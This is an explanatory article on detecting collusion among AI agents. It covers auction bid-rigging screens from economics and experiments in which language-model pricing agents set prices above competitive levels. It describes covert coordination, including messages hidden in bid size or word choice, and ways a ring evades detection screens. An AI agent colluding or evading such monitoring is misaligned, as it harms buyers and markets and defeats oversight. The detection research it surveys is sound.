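# Detecting collusion among AI agents from their bids and rankings

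## What is collusion among AI agents, and what can an observer see?

Organisations now let AI agents, programs that plan and act with little human supervision, bid in auctions, set prices, rank options and divide up work. Many of these arrangements depend on the agents acting separately. An auction seller relies on the bidders to compete, and an employer who asks three agents to rank suppliers wants three independent opinions. Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms the people or the market they should serve. A coalition is a group of agents that act for their joint benefit while appearing to act separately. Economists and competition authorities have looked for coalitions among firms run by people for decades, mostly by studying bids and prices, and their methods are the natural place to start with AI agents.

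Definitions differ on what else collusion requires. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes the classic kind as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. For AI, it drops most of these conditions and counts any unwanted cooperation as collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, uses almost the same phrase. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition as a coordinated departure from rules or norms for an advantage at the expense of others. A definition based on rules can miss conduct that no rule-maker has thought of yet, while applying one based on harm requires working out what would have happened without the cooperation.

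Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, take up that burden for agents that share a task, such as allocating software tickets or hospital transfers. A score F measures how well the agents' joint choices serve the task. A coalition counts as collusive to degree Δ if its choices pull the score at least that far below the score the agents reach in normal operation:

F(normal operation) − F(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ

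Two agents that are merely bad at scheduling would also satisfy the inequality, which is why the definition requires that the members coordinate as well. Coordination is much harder to observe than a poor score.

### Agreement, adaptation and resemblance

The most direct form of coordination is explicit agreement, in which agents exchange messages about a common plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, rates this the easiest form to detect by monitoring communication. It adds that agents may hide their messages in word choice, or in the size or timing of a bid.

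AI agents can coordinate tacitly, without exchanging messages, by watching what the others do and adapting. If rivals match every price cut a pricing agent makes, the agent learns to stop cutting. The rivals' agents learn the same, and prices settle above the competitive level. The law has long distinguished tacit coordination from agreement. In *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?*, a podcast from the law firm Goodwin, an antitrust lawyer explains that a petrol station may copy the price across the street but may not phone its rival to agree on it.

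Agents can also make similar bids or rankings without colluding. Two students who learned from the same faulty textbook make the same mistake in an exam, and a teacher who compares their papers may suspect copying. Human firms differ in staff, information and habits, which limits how similarly they act, but rival firms that use AI agents may rent the same model.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how similarly copies of one model can behave. In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two actions. One wins if the actions match, the other wins if they differ, and predictable players lose. In Foster's version, the matching player should in theory choose each action half the time, so two independent players in that role would agree half the time. Foster repeatedly sent identical prompts to six models in separate conversations. When the models reasoned before answering,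 copies in the matching role agreed at least 90 percent of the time in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and stakes. A random-number tool lowered agreement to about half for three of the models, but copies of a fourth, Gemma 4, still agreed more than 90 percent of the time at the two higher stakes. Rival firms, however, would write their own prompts. In an auction experiment with differing prompts, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, found a real but much weaker link between copies.

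Researchers differ on whether resemblance of this kind is collusion. Reid and colleagues treat correlated decisions separately, and list depleted shared resources and unstable markets among the consequences. Xu and colleagues call any group of bidders a conspiracy if their bids move together in ways that public information does not explain, even without an agreement, because the seller can lose money either way. Under the definition given above, similarity alone does not make a coalition, because copies that happen to bid alike are not acting for their joint benefit.

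That distinction may not last long, though. An agent that knows its opponent is a near copy can reason that the opponent will probably do whatever it does, and so hold back because it expects the other to hold back too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes this style of reasoning among similar agents. An agent that followed it would be cooperating deliberately, without messages or any history to learn from, and an outsider would see only that the agents were similar.

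Intent is not much help in sorting these cases. Idowu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to prove whether a language model meant to coordinate or found a profitable pattern by accident. The firm that deployed it may not have asked for either. Firms can also copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, so a year of bids collected under one name may come from several agents.

### An auction with three bidders

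Suppose a website sells one advertising slot a day to three AI agents, A, B and C. It uses a sealed-bid first-price auction, in which each agent submits one bid without seeing the others, the highest bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. Each agent's value for the slot is private and equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 120.

An agent that bids the slot's full value gains nothing by winning, so each agent bids less. Under a standard result in auction theory, three such bidders each do best by bidding two-thirds of the slot's value to them. On a day when the slot is worth 90 to A, 75 to B and 48 to C, they bid 60, 50 and 32. A wins, pays 60 and makes a profit of 30.

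Now let A and B form a ring, the traditional name for a coalition of bidders. Whichever of them values the slot less stands aside, or puts in a low bid for the sake of appearances. The other has only C to beat. C knows nothing of the ring and goes on bidding two-thirds of its value, so its bids spread evenly between 0 and 80, and a bid of b from A beats C with probability b/80. A's expected profit is

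(90 − b) × b/80

which is greatest at b = 45. C bids 32 and loses, and the seller receives 45 instead of 60. The ring has 15 more to share.

Over many days, the average price falls from 60 to about 51. This drop is smaller than on the day just described because the ring does not control C's bids, and C sometimes wins. If C joined the ring too, the price could fall to the lowest amount the seller accepts. In procurement, where a buyer invites offers and the lowest wins, the same scheme raises the price.

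Language-model agents can do this kind of damage, though not reliably. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) ran auctions with fairly small models from four families. In three of them, collusion cut the seller's revenue by roughly 11 to 12 credits compared with independent bidding. In the fourth, it made almost no difference.

### What the observer holds

The seller never sees what the slot is worth to A, B or C, so it has to rely on their outward behaviour. How much of that behaviour it can observe varies greatly between settings.

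| Record | In the auction |
|---|---|
| One agent's bids | A's bids, day after day |
| Everyone's bids | The bids of A, B and C, matched by day |
| A top choice | On a day with several slots for sale, the one A picks |
| A complete ranking | A's order of all the slots, from most to least wanted |
| Responses to designed tests | The agents' bids on days when the seller has changed something on purpose |

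A designed test can distinguish cases that look the same in ordinary bids. Suppose the seller announces that B will not be allowed to bid tomorrow, and the slot is again worth 90 to A. An honest A lowers its bid from 60 to 45 because it has one fewer rival. If A is in a ring with B and has the higher value, it was already bidding 45 and has no reason to change its bid. Since the seller doesn't know A's value each day, it would have to repeat the test on many days and compare A's average bids.

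### Telling a ring from bad luck

A price of 45 on one day is weak evidence of collusion. Three honest bidders produce a price that low or lower on about 18 days in 100, because none of them wants the slot much on those days. To judge a longer run of prices, the seller needs a null model, which is a description of how honest agents would behave. Under the null model in this example, the three agents' values vary independently and each agent bids two-thirds of its value, so the average price is 60.

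The seller can then build a screen, a statistical test on bids, prices or choices that picks out behaviour worth investigating. In this example, the screen flags the auction whenever the price averages below 55 over 25 days. The false-positive rate, the share of honest agents, pairs or markets that a screen wrongly flags, is about 6 percent. Power, the probability that a screen flags collusion when it is present, is about 89 percent against the ring of A and B. A seller who wanted fewer false positives could lower the threshold to 50. The screen would then flag honest bidders only about once in a thousand runs, but it would miss the ring two times out of three.

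All of these figures depend on the null model. If a quiet season cuts every agent's value by a sixth, the honest average price falls to 50, and a screen set at 55 flags nearly every honest trio. Collecting more days of data makes this worse, because each honest trio's average price then lands closer to 50 and falls below 55 more often.

A partial remedy is to use the residual bid, the part that public information doesn't explain. If A's past bids suggest 50 for a day with this much website traffic, and A bids 60, the residual is 10. Xu and colleagues write each bid as the sum of an effect common to the whole round, a lasting habit of the bidder, the bidder's response to public features of the item, and a residual. This split depends on which information the observer includes. If A and B both read a traffic forecast that the observer left out, their residuals will rise and fall together even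 if they aren't colluding.

An observer can study the marginal distribution, which is the pattern of one agent's bids, or the joint distribution, which is the pattern of several agents' bids together, including how they vary with one another. Suppose A and B each bid 60 on half the days and 40 on the other half. Their bids will match on about half the days if they choose independently, and every day if they move in step. A's bids look the same in both cases, so an observer has to compare them with B's day by day to tell the difference.

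### Detecting, naming and proving

An average price that is low compared with a sound null model is evidence that some coalition exists, but it does not identify the members. In the example, a ring of A and C would lower the price by the same amount as a ring of A and B, so to identify the members the seller needs everyone's bids or a test that treats the agents differently.

Naming the colluders also gets harder as the market grows. Three bidders can form four coalitions (three pairs, or all of them together), while ten can form 1,013. Even a seller who checks only pairs has 45 to check among ten bidders. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent per pair, the seller should expect to flag about two pairs even if every bidder is honest.

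Even if the bids do single out A and B, the seller still has to prove that they agreed. The two may have exchanged messages or learned from each other's past bids, or they may share a model or an owner. In a live auction market on the Ethereum blockchain, Xu and colleagues found five pairs of bidding identities that moved almost in lockstep and hardly ever outbid each other, as members of a ring would, but each pair belonged to a single operator. Running several identities is lawful there, and Xu and colleagues know of no statistic computed from behaviour that would distinguish such a pair from a conspiracy. Reid and colleagues likewise call tacit collusion hard to establish after the fact. To prove an agreement, an investigator has to look beyond the bids to ownership records, the agents' messages and the instructions their firms gave them.

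## How are bidding rings among human firms detected?

Most methods for detecting rings come from public procurement, such as contracts to repave a road, where the lowest bid wins. Ring members not meant to win either don't bid or submit phony bids high enough to lose.

The Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015) describes such a ring among dairies that supplied milk to schools. Whichever dairy had won a school district's contract the year before kept it. The other dairies agreed not to compete for that district, and submitted deliberately high bids when needed to make sure the incumbent won. After participants confessed, the state sued 13 dairies on behalf of 451 school districts.

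Phony bids can help an observer detect a bidding ring. An honest firm bases its bid on what the job would cost it, while a firm that has agreed to lose only has to bid more than the winner.

### Losing bids that ignore costs

*Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Porter and Zona, 1993) studied state highway contracts on which several ring members usually bid. One of them bid seriously and the others submitted phony higher bids. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) describes the test as a comparison of two statistical models, one that predicts which firm bids lowest and one that predicts the order of all the bids. If every firm is honest, the same costs determine both the lowest bidder and the order, so the two models should give each cost the same weight.

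A simple version shows why. Suppose firms differ only in the distance x from their depot to the job, and firm i bids lowest with probability

exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

If β is −0.05 per mile, a firm that is 20 miles closer than a rival is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely to bid lowest. If two honest losing bidders differ by the same 20 miles, the closer one should also be about 2.7 times as likely as the other to have bid lower. If phony bidders choose their numbers without regard to distance, the closer one is no more likely than the other to have bid lower. Porter and Zona found that the bids and ranks of firms outside the ring followed measures of cost, while the ranks of the ring's higher bids did not.

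Porter and Zona (1999), in *Ohio School Milk Markets*, similarly compared the bids of a group of Cincinnati dairies in the 1980s with those of a control group, and found the Cincinnati bids consistent with collusion. They estimated that the ring raised prices by about 6.5 percent. Gabrielli and Willington (2020), in *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions*, estimated a similar increase of about 7 percent. They did not need a control group because they used an economic model of bidding to estimate what competitive prices would have been.

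Both of Porter and Zona's studies assume that honest bids follow costs that an observer can measure. The studies also require honest firms for comparison, and Porter and Zona say they could detect the highway ring only because some firms were outside it. A more careful ring could escape detection by setting each phony bid a fixed percentage above the firm's honest bid, which would keep the ranking of bids in line with costs. Bajari and Ye list the markets in both studies among those where firms are known to have rigged bids, though the evidence in Ohio was confessions, because the state's case settled before trial.

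### Independence and exchangeability

Bajari and Ye wanted a test for markets where nobody yet knows whether a ring exists. In their model, each firm knows its own cost for the job, and everyone knows public facts, written z, such as each firm's distance from the site and spare capacity. They prove that competitive bids must satisfy five conditions, two of which are easy to check.

One is conditional independence. Once an observer has accounted for z, one firm's bid should carry no information about another's. If G is the probability distribution of the bids b, then

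G(b₁, …, b_N; z) = G₁(b₁; z) × … × G_N(b_N; z)

The other is exchangeability, which means that a firm should respond to its rivals' costs and not to who they are. If two firms swapped locations, their patterns of bidding should swap too. For every reordering π of the firms,

Gᵢ(b; z₁, …, z_N) = G_π(i)(b; z_π(1), …, z_π(N))

An honest firm bids lower when a rival has a depot near the site, and it should cut its bid by the same amount whichever rival that is. But a ring member has no reason to cut its bid when the nearby firm belongs to the same ring.

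The invented figures below can be checked against both conditions. Firms A, B and C bid on six paving jobs, and for each job either B or C has a depot near the site. Each figure is a residual bid, the part of the bid in thousands of dollars that is not explained by the job's size and every firm's distance from it, when all rivals are treated alike.

| Job | A's nearby rival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
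| 1 | B | +4 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | C | −3 | −2 | +3 |
| 3 | B | +2 | +1 | −4 |
| 4 | C | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| 5 | B | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| 6 | C | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The observer checks independence by correlating the columns. The correlation is close to zero for A and C (−0.02) and for B and C (0.07), but it is 0.95 for A and B. If residuals follow a bell curve, two independent firms would show a correlation that strong in only about 3 out of 1,000 sets of six jobs.

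To check exchangeability, the observer compares A's bids when B is the nearby rival with its bids when C is. A's residual averages +3 when B is nearby and −3 when C is, so A bids about $6,000 higher against B than against C, as it might if A and B were colluding.

Bajari and Ye ran regression versions of these tests on 495 seal-coating contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota between 1994 and 1998. Seal coating extends the life of a road. Nearly all the bidders passed, but two pairs, firms 2 and 4 and firms 2 and 5, each failed at least one test. The owners of firms 2 and 5 had earlier been punished for rigging seal-coat bids together.

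They then calculated the profit margins that the bids would imply under three explanations: no ring, a ring of firms 2 and 4, or a ring of firms 2 and 5. Both rings implied margins far above what two veteran contractors had told them was realistic, and the probability of competition was close to 1, even though the same bids had first made both pairs look suspicious. Past punishments don't settle whether the firms colluded on these bids, because firm 2's owner went to prison for conduct in the mid-1980s, a decade before the bids were made.

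Honest firms can fail the independence test when something they share moves their bids together, like the advertising bidders who read the same traffic forecast. Bajari and Ye mention that seal-coat bidders typically get quotes from the same subcontractors and suppliers. An observer can allow for anything that raises every bid on a job equally, but can't allow for a supplier that only two of the bidders use if its prices are unknown.

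A ring can pass every test of this kind. Suppose all the firms in a market work out their honest bids and multiply them by 1.1. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, and look just like those of honest firms whose costs are 10 percent higher. An observer would have to know the firms' true costs to tell the difference. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had been this careful. They also show that if the public facts never vary from job to job, an observer cannot distinguish competition from a ring that includes only some of the firms by looking at bids alone.

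### The spread of bids in a single tender

Variance screens are statistics computed from the bids in one tender (a single invitation to bid), so they need no data on costs. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) applies them to railway-infrastructure contracts, with screens built from quantities such as the average bid, the standard deviation of all the bids, and the standard deviation of the losing bids.

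The simplest measure is the coefficient of variation of the bids, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Suppose four honest firms bid 90, 97, 104 and 109. Their costs differ, so their bids do too, and the coefficient is 8.3 percent. Now suppose the four form a ring. The chosen winner bids 106, and the others bid a little higher, at 111, 112 and 113. The coefficient falls to 2.8 percent.

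A second screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. The ratio is higher for the ring (5) than for the honest firms (1.2) because the phony bids are close together and well above the winning bid.

Both screens depend on honest bids being reasonably spread out. Honest firms with nearly identical costs would look like a ring, and so might honest AI agents built on the same model. A ring could also escape detection by scattering its phony bids.

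Huber and Imhof (2019) combined many screens with machine learning. They trained models on tenders already labelled as collusive or competitive, then used the models to classify new tenders. One model was the lasso, a form of regression that discards predictors of little value. Another averaged the predictions of decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), this work dealt only with rings that include every bidder in a tender. An incomplete ring is harder to detect because its bids are mixed with honest ones. Suppose three ring members bid 111, 112 and 113 against three honest firms that bid 104, 121 and 130. The coefficient of variation is 0.9 percent for the ring's bids alone, but 7.9 percent for all six, which is close to the honest tender above.

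In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) sort bidders into possible coalitions and compute the screens for each one. Using four machine learning methods and data from Switzerland, Japan and Italy, they classified 90 percent of coalitions correctly. Screens for the variance and uniformity of bids were the most important predictors in every data set. That accuracy would be less useful in a market where rings are so rare that most flags fall on honest firms. *Deep learning for detecting bid rigging* (2021) uses neural networks to flag individual cartel participants.

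Good results in three countries do not guarantee that a program trained in one will work in another, but Idowu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Huber and others in which models trained in one jurisdiction transferred effectively to others. The labels are a harder problem. The examples of collusion come from known cartels, so the programs learn to recognise the kinds of ring that authorities have already caught. If a ring went unnoticed, its tenders may be in the training data as examples of competition.

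### Missing bids and repeated rounds

When a ring leaves a gap between the chosen winner and the phony bids, the winner could have charged more. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, turn that observation into a test. They studied two sets of Japanese public works auctions, 7,111 held by cities between 2004 and 2018 and 78,272 held by a national ministry between 2001 and 2006. For every bid they computed

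Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

where the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. With a reserve of 100 and bids of 94, 97 and 98, the winner's Δ is −0.03 and the losers' are 0.03 and 0.04. In both data sets, remarkably few bids had a Δ close to zero, so very narrow wins and losses were rare.

Let c be a firm's cost and D(b) its probability of winning with a bid of b. If b is the honest firm's best bid, it must earn at least as much on average as any higher bid b′:

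(b − c)D(b) ≥ (b′ − c)D(b′)

Rearranging gives

bD(b) − b′D(b′) ≥ c[D(b) − D(b′)] ≥ 0

The last step holds because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often. Bidding 2 percent more must therefore reduce a firm's chance of winning by about 2 percent or more. Suppose a firm bids in 1,000 auctions and wins 100. If it had bid 2 percent higher every time, it should have lost at least two of those 100. If no rival ever came within 2 percent of its winning bids, it would have lost none, so it could have made more profit by bidding higher.

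A real firm bids without knowing what its rivals will do, so the inequality concerns its beliefs. Chassang and colleagues prove that the average of those beliefs over many auctions must come close to the actual results if firms learn the outcomes. The observer must also select auctions using only facts the firm knew when it bid. An observer who looked only at auctions the firm won would find a winning rate of 100 percent, which no honest bidder could have expected.

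Analysts can also test whether firms would have gained by bidding less. Half of the losing bids in the city auctions exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2 percent of the reserve price, so cutting a bid by 2 percent would have raised a firm's chance of winning by 349 percent on average. A firm that bids 100 for a job costing 90 makes 10 if it wins. If it bid 98, it would make only 8 but win about four and a half times as often. An honest firm would decline to make that cut only if its margin were at most about 2.6 percent of its bid. Chassang and colleagues' method takes the margins an analyst considers plausible and estimates the largest share of bids that could be competitive.

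The test works even if firms' costs are correlated, and however much firms know about one another, so shared suppliers do not set it off. That would be an advantage with AI agents that run on the same model. But the test assumes that honest firms bid well, so an AI agent that habitually bid too low could fail it without colluding. It also assumes that winning one job does not change the cost of the next, for example by using up a firm's capacity. The inequality detects only bids that could not be optimal at any plausible cost, so a ring that applies the 1.1 multiplier would pass.

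Chassang and colleagues checked their test on four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority had accused of collusion, which made electric traffic signs, bridge structures, pre-stressed concrete and floodgates. In three of the four industries, the gap around zero disappeared once the authority began investigating. The exception was pre-stressed concrete, where the firms at first denied the charges and seem to have gone on colluding for some time. The gap was also much weaker among bids below 80 percent of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely. The researchers caution that failing their test does not prove collusion.

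Kawai and Nakabayashi had earlier used a different test for collusion on the same national auctions, examining how bids correlate between rounds. Chassang and colleagues describe this test briefly. The ministry kept its reserve price secret. If every bid was above it, the ministry announced the lowest bid and invited new ones, up to twice. About a quarter of the auctions, some 19,000, went beyond the first round.

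Suppose A bids 100.1 in the first round and B bids 100.3, and the round fails because both bids are above the reserve price. If the two are honest and otherwise similar, B should have a fair chance of undercutting A in the second round after such a close first one. If a ring has chosen A to win, B must bid above A again. When the narrow leader of the first round almost always leads the second, chance is an unlikely explanation. This comparison requires a failed first round. A ring that knew the reserve price could avoid it by bidding just below the reserve, since there would then be no second round.

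### Groups that bid together to move an average

Some public buyers distrust very low offers and award the contract to a bid near the average. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) studies such auctions for Italian roadworks. Each firm offers a discount on the reserve price. The buyer sets aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averages the rest to get A1. It then averages the remaining discounts above A1 to get A2. The highest discount below A2 wins.

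With 50 firms offering 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 50 percent, A1 is 25.5 and A2 is 35.5. The firm offering 35 percent wins. In an ordinary auction the firm offering 50 percent would have won.

A group of firms can move these averages much more than a single firm can. Suppose 43 independent firms offer discounts between 17 and 18 percent, and a group controls the other seven bids, offering 18.1 percent once and at least 56 percent six times. The buyer sets aside the five highest discounts, but the sixth stays in and raises the averages enough for the 18.1 percent bid to win. This only works if many of the group's members bid, so the group leaves evidence in both who enters and what they bid.

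To test entry, Conley and Decarolis count how often members of a suspected group bid in the same auction. They compare this count with the counts for other groups of firms matched on size, capital, distance from the work and legal qualifications. To test bids, they remove the group's bids from an auction, recalculate A1, and compare the change with the change from removing a matched group's bids. A result near either end of the comparison range is unusual. If a group falls at the 3rd percentile in one auction and the 96th in another, its distances from the nearer end are 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A low total over several auctions suggests coordination.

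A criminal case provided a strong check on both tests. In 2008 a court in Turin ruled on 276 auctions that eight cartels, totaling 95 firms, had rigged. The evidence included confessions and intercepted phone calls. The cartels' members made up at most a tenth of the firms in the market but won about 80 percent of the auctions in the surrounding region.

Entry looked coordinated in all eight cartels. The cartel that won the most had 19 firms, and as many as 16 of them bid in a single auction, while matched groups almost never had more than ten firms bidding. The bid test detected six of the eight cartels. One of the two it missed had coordinated only occasionally. In the other, members who took part irregularly made the extreme bids, while a few designated winners bid normally. Conley and Decarolis had tested the members who most often appeared together, and these turned out to be the designated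 winners.

Their null model has an unusual weakness, because the matched groups may also contain undetected colluders. Requiring groups to have bid together in more auctions can make this worse. Honest firms seldom attend dozens of the same auctions by coincidence, so a larger share of the remaining comparison groups is likely to be cartels, and a colluding group looks ordinary when compared with them.

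Finding a group that nobody suspects is harder still, since hundreds of firms can form far too many groups to test. Conley and Decarolis used the Turin cartels to learn which ties between firms, such as shared staff or subcontracts, predict cartel membership. They then sorted firms into clusters by those ties and tested the clusters. In the Turin data, six clusters contained at least three members of the same cartel, and the tests flagged five of these and none of the other eight. This was an easy trial, because Conley and Decarolis had built the method from the same data. In 802 later auctions with no known cartel, the entry test flagged 42 of 49 clusters.

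The method performed poorly even in Turin when it formed the groups from bids and attendance alone, without the business ties. An observer who knows AI agents only by their bids would be in the same position.

These groups are also an exception to the idea that collusion harms the buyer. In theory, firms acting alone in such an auction would all offer a discount of zero, because any single firm offering more would be eliminated. Competition between the groups raised winning discounts to 13 percent on average, which helped the buyer and hurt the firms outside the groups.

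### Screening by competition authorities

Agencies in countries including Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States run algorithms over procurement bids, according to Chassang and colleagues. Idowu and colleagues describe a process in which automatic screening produces flags and risk scores, and investigators then examine the flagged cases in depth. A flag can also prompt ring members to apply for leniency, the reduced penalty that many authorities offer to firms that confess.

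Electricity regulators have gone furthest towards continuous screening. They routinely check bids and prices for signs of collusion, such as prices that bunch together or generators that hold back capacity at the same time. In recent work that Idowu and colleagues review, Proz and Huber (2025) added machine learning to these screens in markets that sell power for the next day, and detected collusion better than with the screens alone. Duso and colleagues (2025) proposed screening firms' public statements for signals to competitors.

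Firms can adapt once they know that an authority is screening. Some economists have worried that screening could even strengthen a cartel by giving its members a more effective threat against any member who defects. A companion paper to the missing-bids study finds that cartels cannot exploit screening in this way if the policy relies on tests that are valid regardless of what the firms know about one another.

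## Do high prices show that AI agents are colluding?

Most experiments on collusion among pricing agents use a simpler test than the bid screens that authorities run on human firms. Researchers build a market in which they know every firm's costs and how much customers will buy at each price, so they can calculate what competing firms would earn. They then check whether the agents earn more than that.

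### The profit index

The test needs two benchmarks. At the competitive benchmark, neither firm could earn more by changing its own price while its rival's price stayed the same. At the monopoly benchmark, both firms charge the price that maximises their combined profit, as they would under a single owner. The profit index places observed profit between the two:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

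The index is 0 when the agents earn what competitors would and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would.

Many experiments use the same simulated market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price of about 1.47, each firm earns 22.29 per period. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each firm sells less but earns 33.75.

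Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a paper they updated in 2026, put two agents in this market that both ran on GPT-5.2, a language model released in December 2025. The agents earned an average of 27.19 each, so the index is

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43

An index this high needs explaining, because each firm has a reason to cut its price. When both charge 1.92, a firm that drops to 1.66 raises its profit to about 41 and lowers its rival's to about 20. Economists usually explain sustained high prices by firms' fear of punishment, in which rivals respond to a price cut by cutting their prices too.

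### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that fairly simple programs could learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a technique in which a program keeps a table of scores for each price it could charge in each situation, such as after a particular pair of prices last period. Each time it charges a price, it updates that price's score:

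new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × (profit now + δ × best score available next period)

Here w sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program tries many prices at random early on and gradually settles on those with the highest scores. The programs exchanged no messages and had no instructions to collude, but their prices settled above the competitive level.

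Calvano and colleagues then forced one trained program to cut its price. Its rival cut its own price in response, and over several periods both returned to high prices. The researchers took this as evidence that the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then forgive it. Sceptics replied that firms were unlikely to use such programs, because they take a long time to train and competitors can easily exploit them.

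Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Hartline, Long and Zhang summarise that work in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), reporting that prices rose substantially in two-firm markets after both firms switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. This comparison uses the earlier prices as a benchmark, so it doesn't require knowing the stations' costs. But a price rise alone doesn't show what the software was doing. It may have learned to avoid price wars, or it may have predicted more accurately than a manager what drivers would pay.

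### Language-model agents

Language models need no special training to set prices, which removes one of the sceptics' objections. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both firms over 300 periods. Each agent received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without telling it the demand formula or that its rival was a program.

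The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both instructed the agent to explore different prices. The profit prompt also instructed it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The undercutting prompt instead included the statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. With the profit prompt, total profit came close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.62, which gives an index of about 0.55. A firm could therefore push its agent towards cartel prices by including a harmless-looking sentence in the prompt.

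Results on newer models vary. GPT-5.2's index of 0.43 was well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result with the same profit prompt. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

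Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in first-price auctions with two bidders who each valued the item at v. In theory, competition should drive both bids up to v and leave no profit. Bidders earned 0.115v on average when their prompt emphasised that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.006v when it emphasised that higher bids win more often. If both had bid zero and split the wins, they would have earned 0.5v each, so the index was 0.23 under the first prompt and 0.01 under the second.

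Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by estimating how each pricing agent's price depended on the previous period's prices. After a rival cut its price by 1, agents given the profit prompt cut theirs by about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for agents given the undercutting prompt. Agents given the profit prompt also changed their own prices more slowly, so their reactions lasted longer. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

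But ordinary competition would produce a similar pattern. In this market, a firm's most profitable price is about 1.66 when its rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when its rival charges 1.47. A self-interested firm that expected its rival to repeat last period's price would therefore respond to a price cut by cutting its own price about 40% as much, which is more than the agents cut theirs. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, so worry about price wars can raise prices, even if the agents' written reasoning is otherwise poor evidence.

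### When prices and profits disagree

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which both buyers and sellers were language models. Each of the five sellers could sell one lot of metal per round, which cost the seller $80, and each of the five buyers valued a lot at $100. A trade occurred whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price. The researchers ran ten sessions of 30 rounds in which GPT-4.1 sellers could message one another, and ten in which they could not.

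| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, and pressure from the CEO for high margins | $96.26 | $378 |

Sellers who could talk asked higher prices and coordinated more, but they earned less. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 lots, compared with about 80 for sellers who couldn't talk. Under pressure from the CEO, they sold only about 23 of a possible 150. The uncertainty ranges for profit overlap, so the ranking by profit is not firm. Still, the sellers under pressure would look the most suspicious judged by prices and the least suspicious judged by profits.

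The competitive benchmark in this market is also open to question. Agrawal and colleagues set it at $90, halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100. But at any price between those two, all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy, so supply equals demand. Whether $91 is too high therefore depends on a convention about how buyers and sellers should split the gains from trade.

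### High prices without collusion

Outside a simulation, the observer rarely knows the firms' costs, so colluding firms can look like honest firms with higher costs, as the ring that multiplied its bids by 1.1 did. In the two-firm pricing market, GPT-4 agents with a cost of 1 charged an average of about 1.69 under the undercutting prompt, which is what honest firms with a cost of 1.25 would charge.

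Poor learning can also keep prices high. Suppose a simple program tries a price of 1.66 only in periods when its rival charges 1.47. It earns about 20 each time and records 1.66 as a bad price. Later the rival charges 1.92, and a price of 1.66 would now earn 41, but the program has stopped experimenting and relies on its old score. Both programs may keep charging 1.92 even though neither has learned to punish price cuts. Buyers pay as much as they would to a cartel, but the agents are making a mistake that a better program would correct by cutting its price.

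Some economists think this explains part of the Q-learning evidence. Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that results that look collusive can come from too little exploration. Den Boer and colleagues (2022) examined the algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used and concluded that the simulations did not give enough evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. The forced price cut is relevant to this dispute because we would not expect a program that was merely stuck to respond to a cut and then return to the high price.

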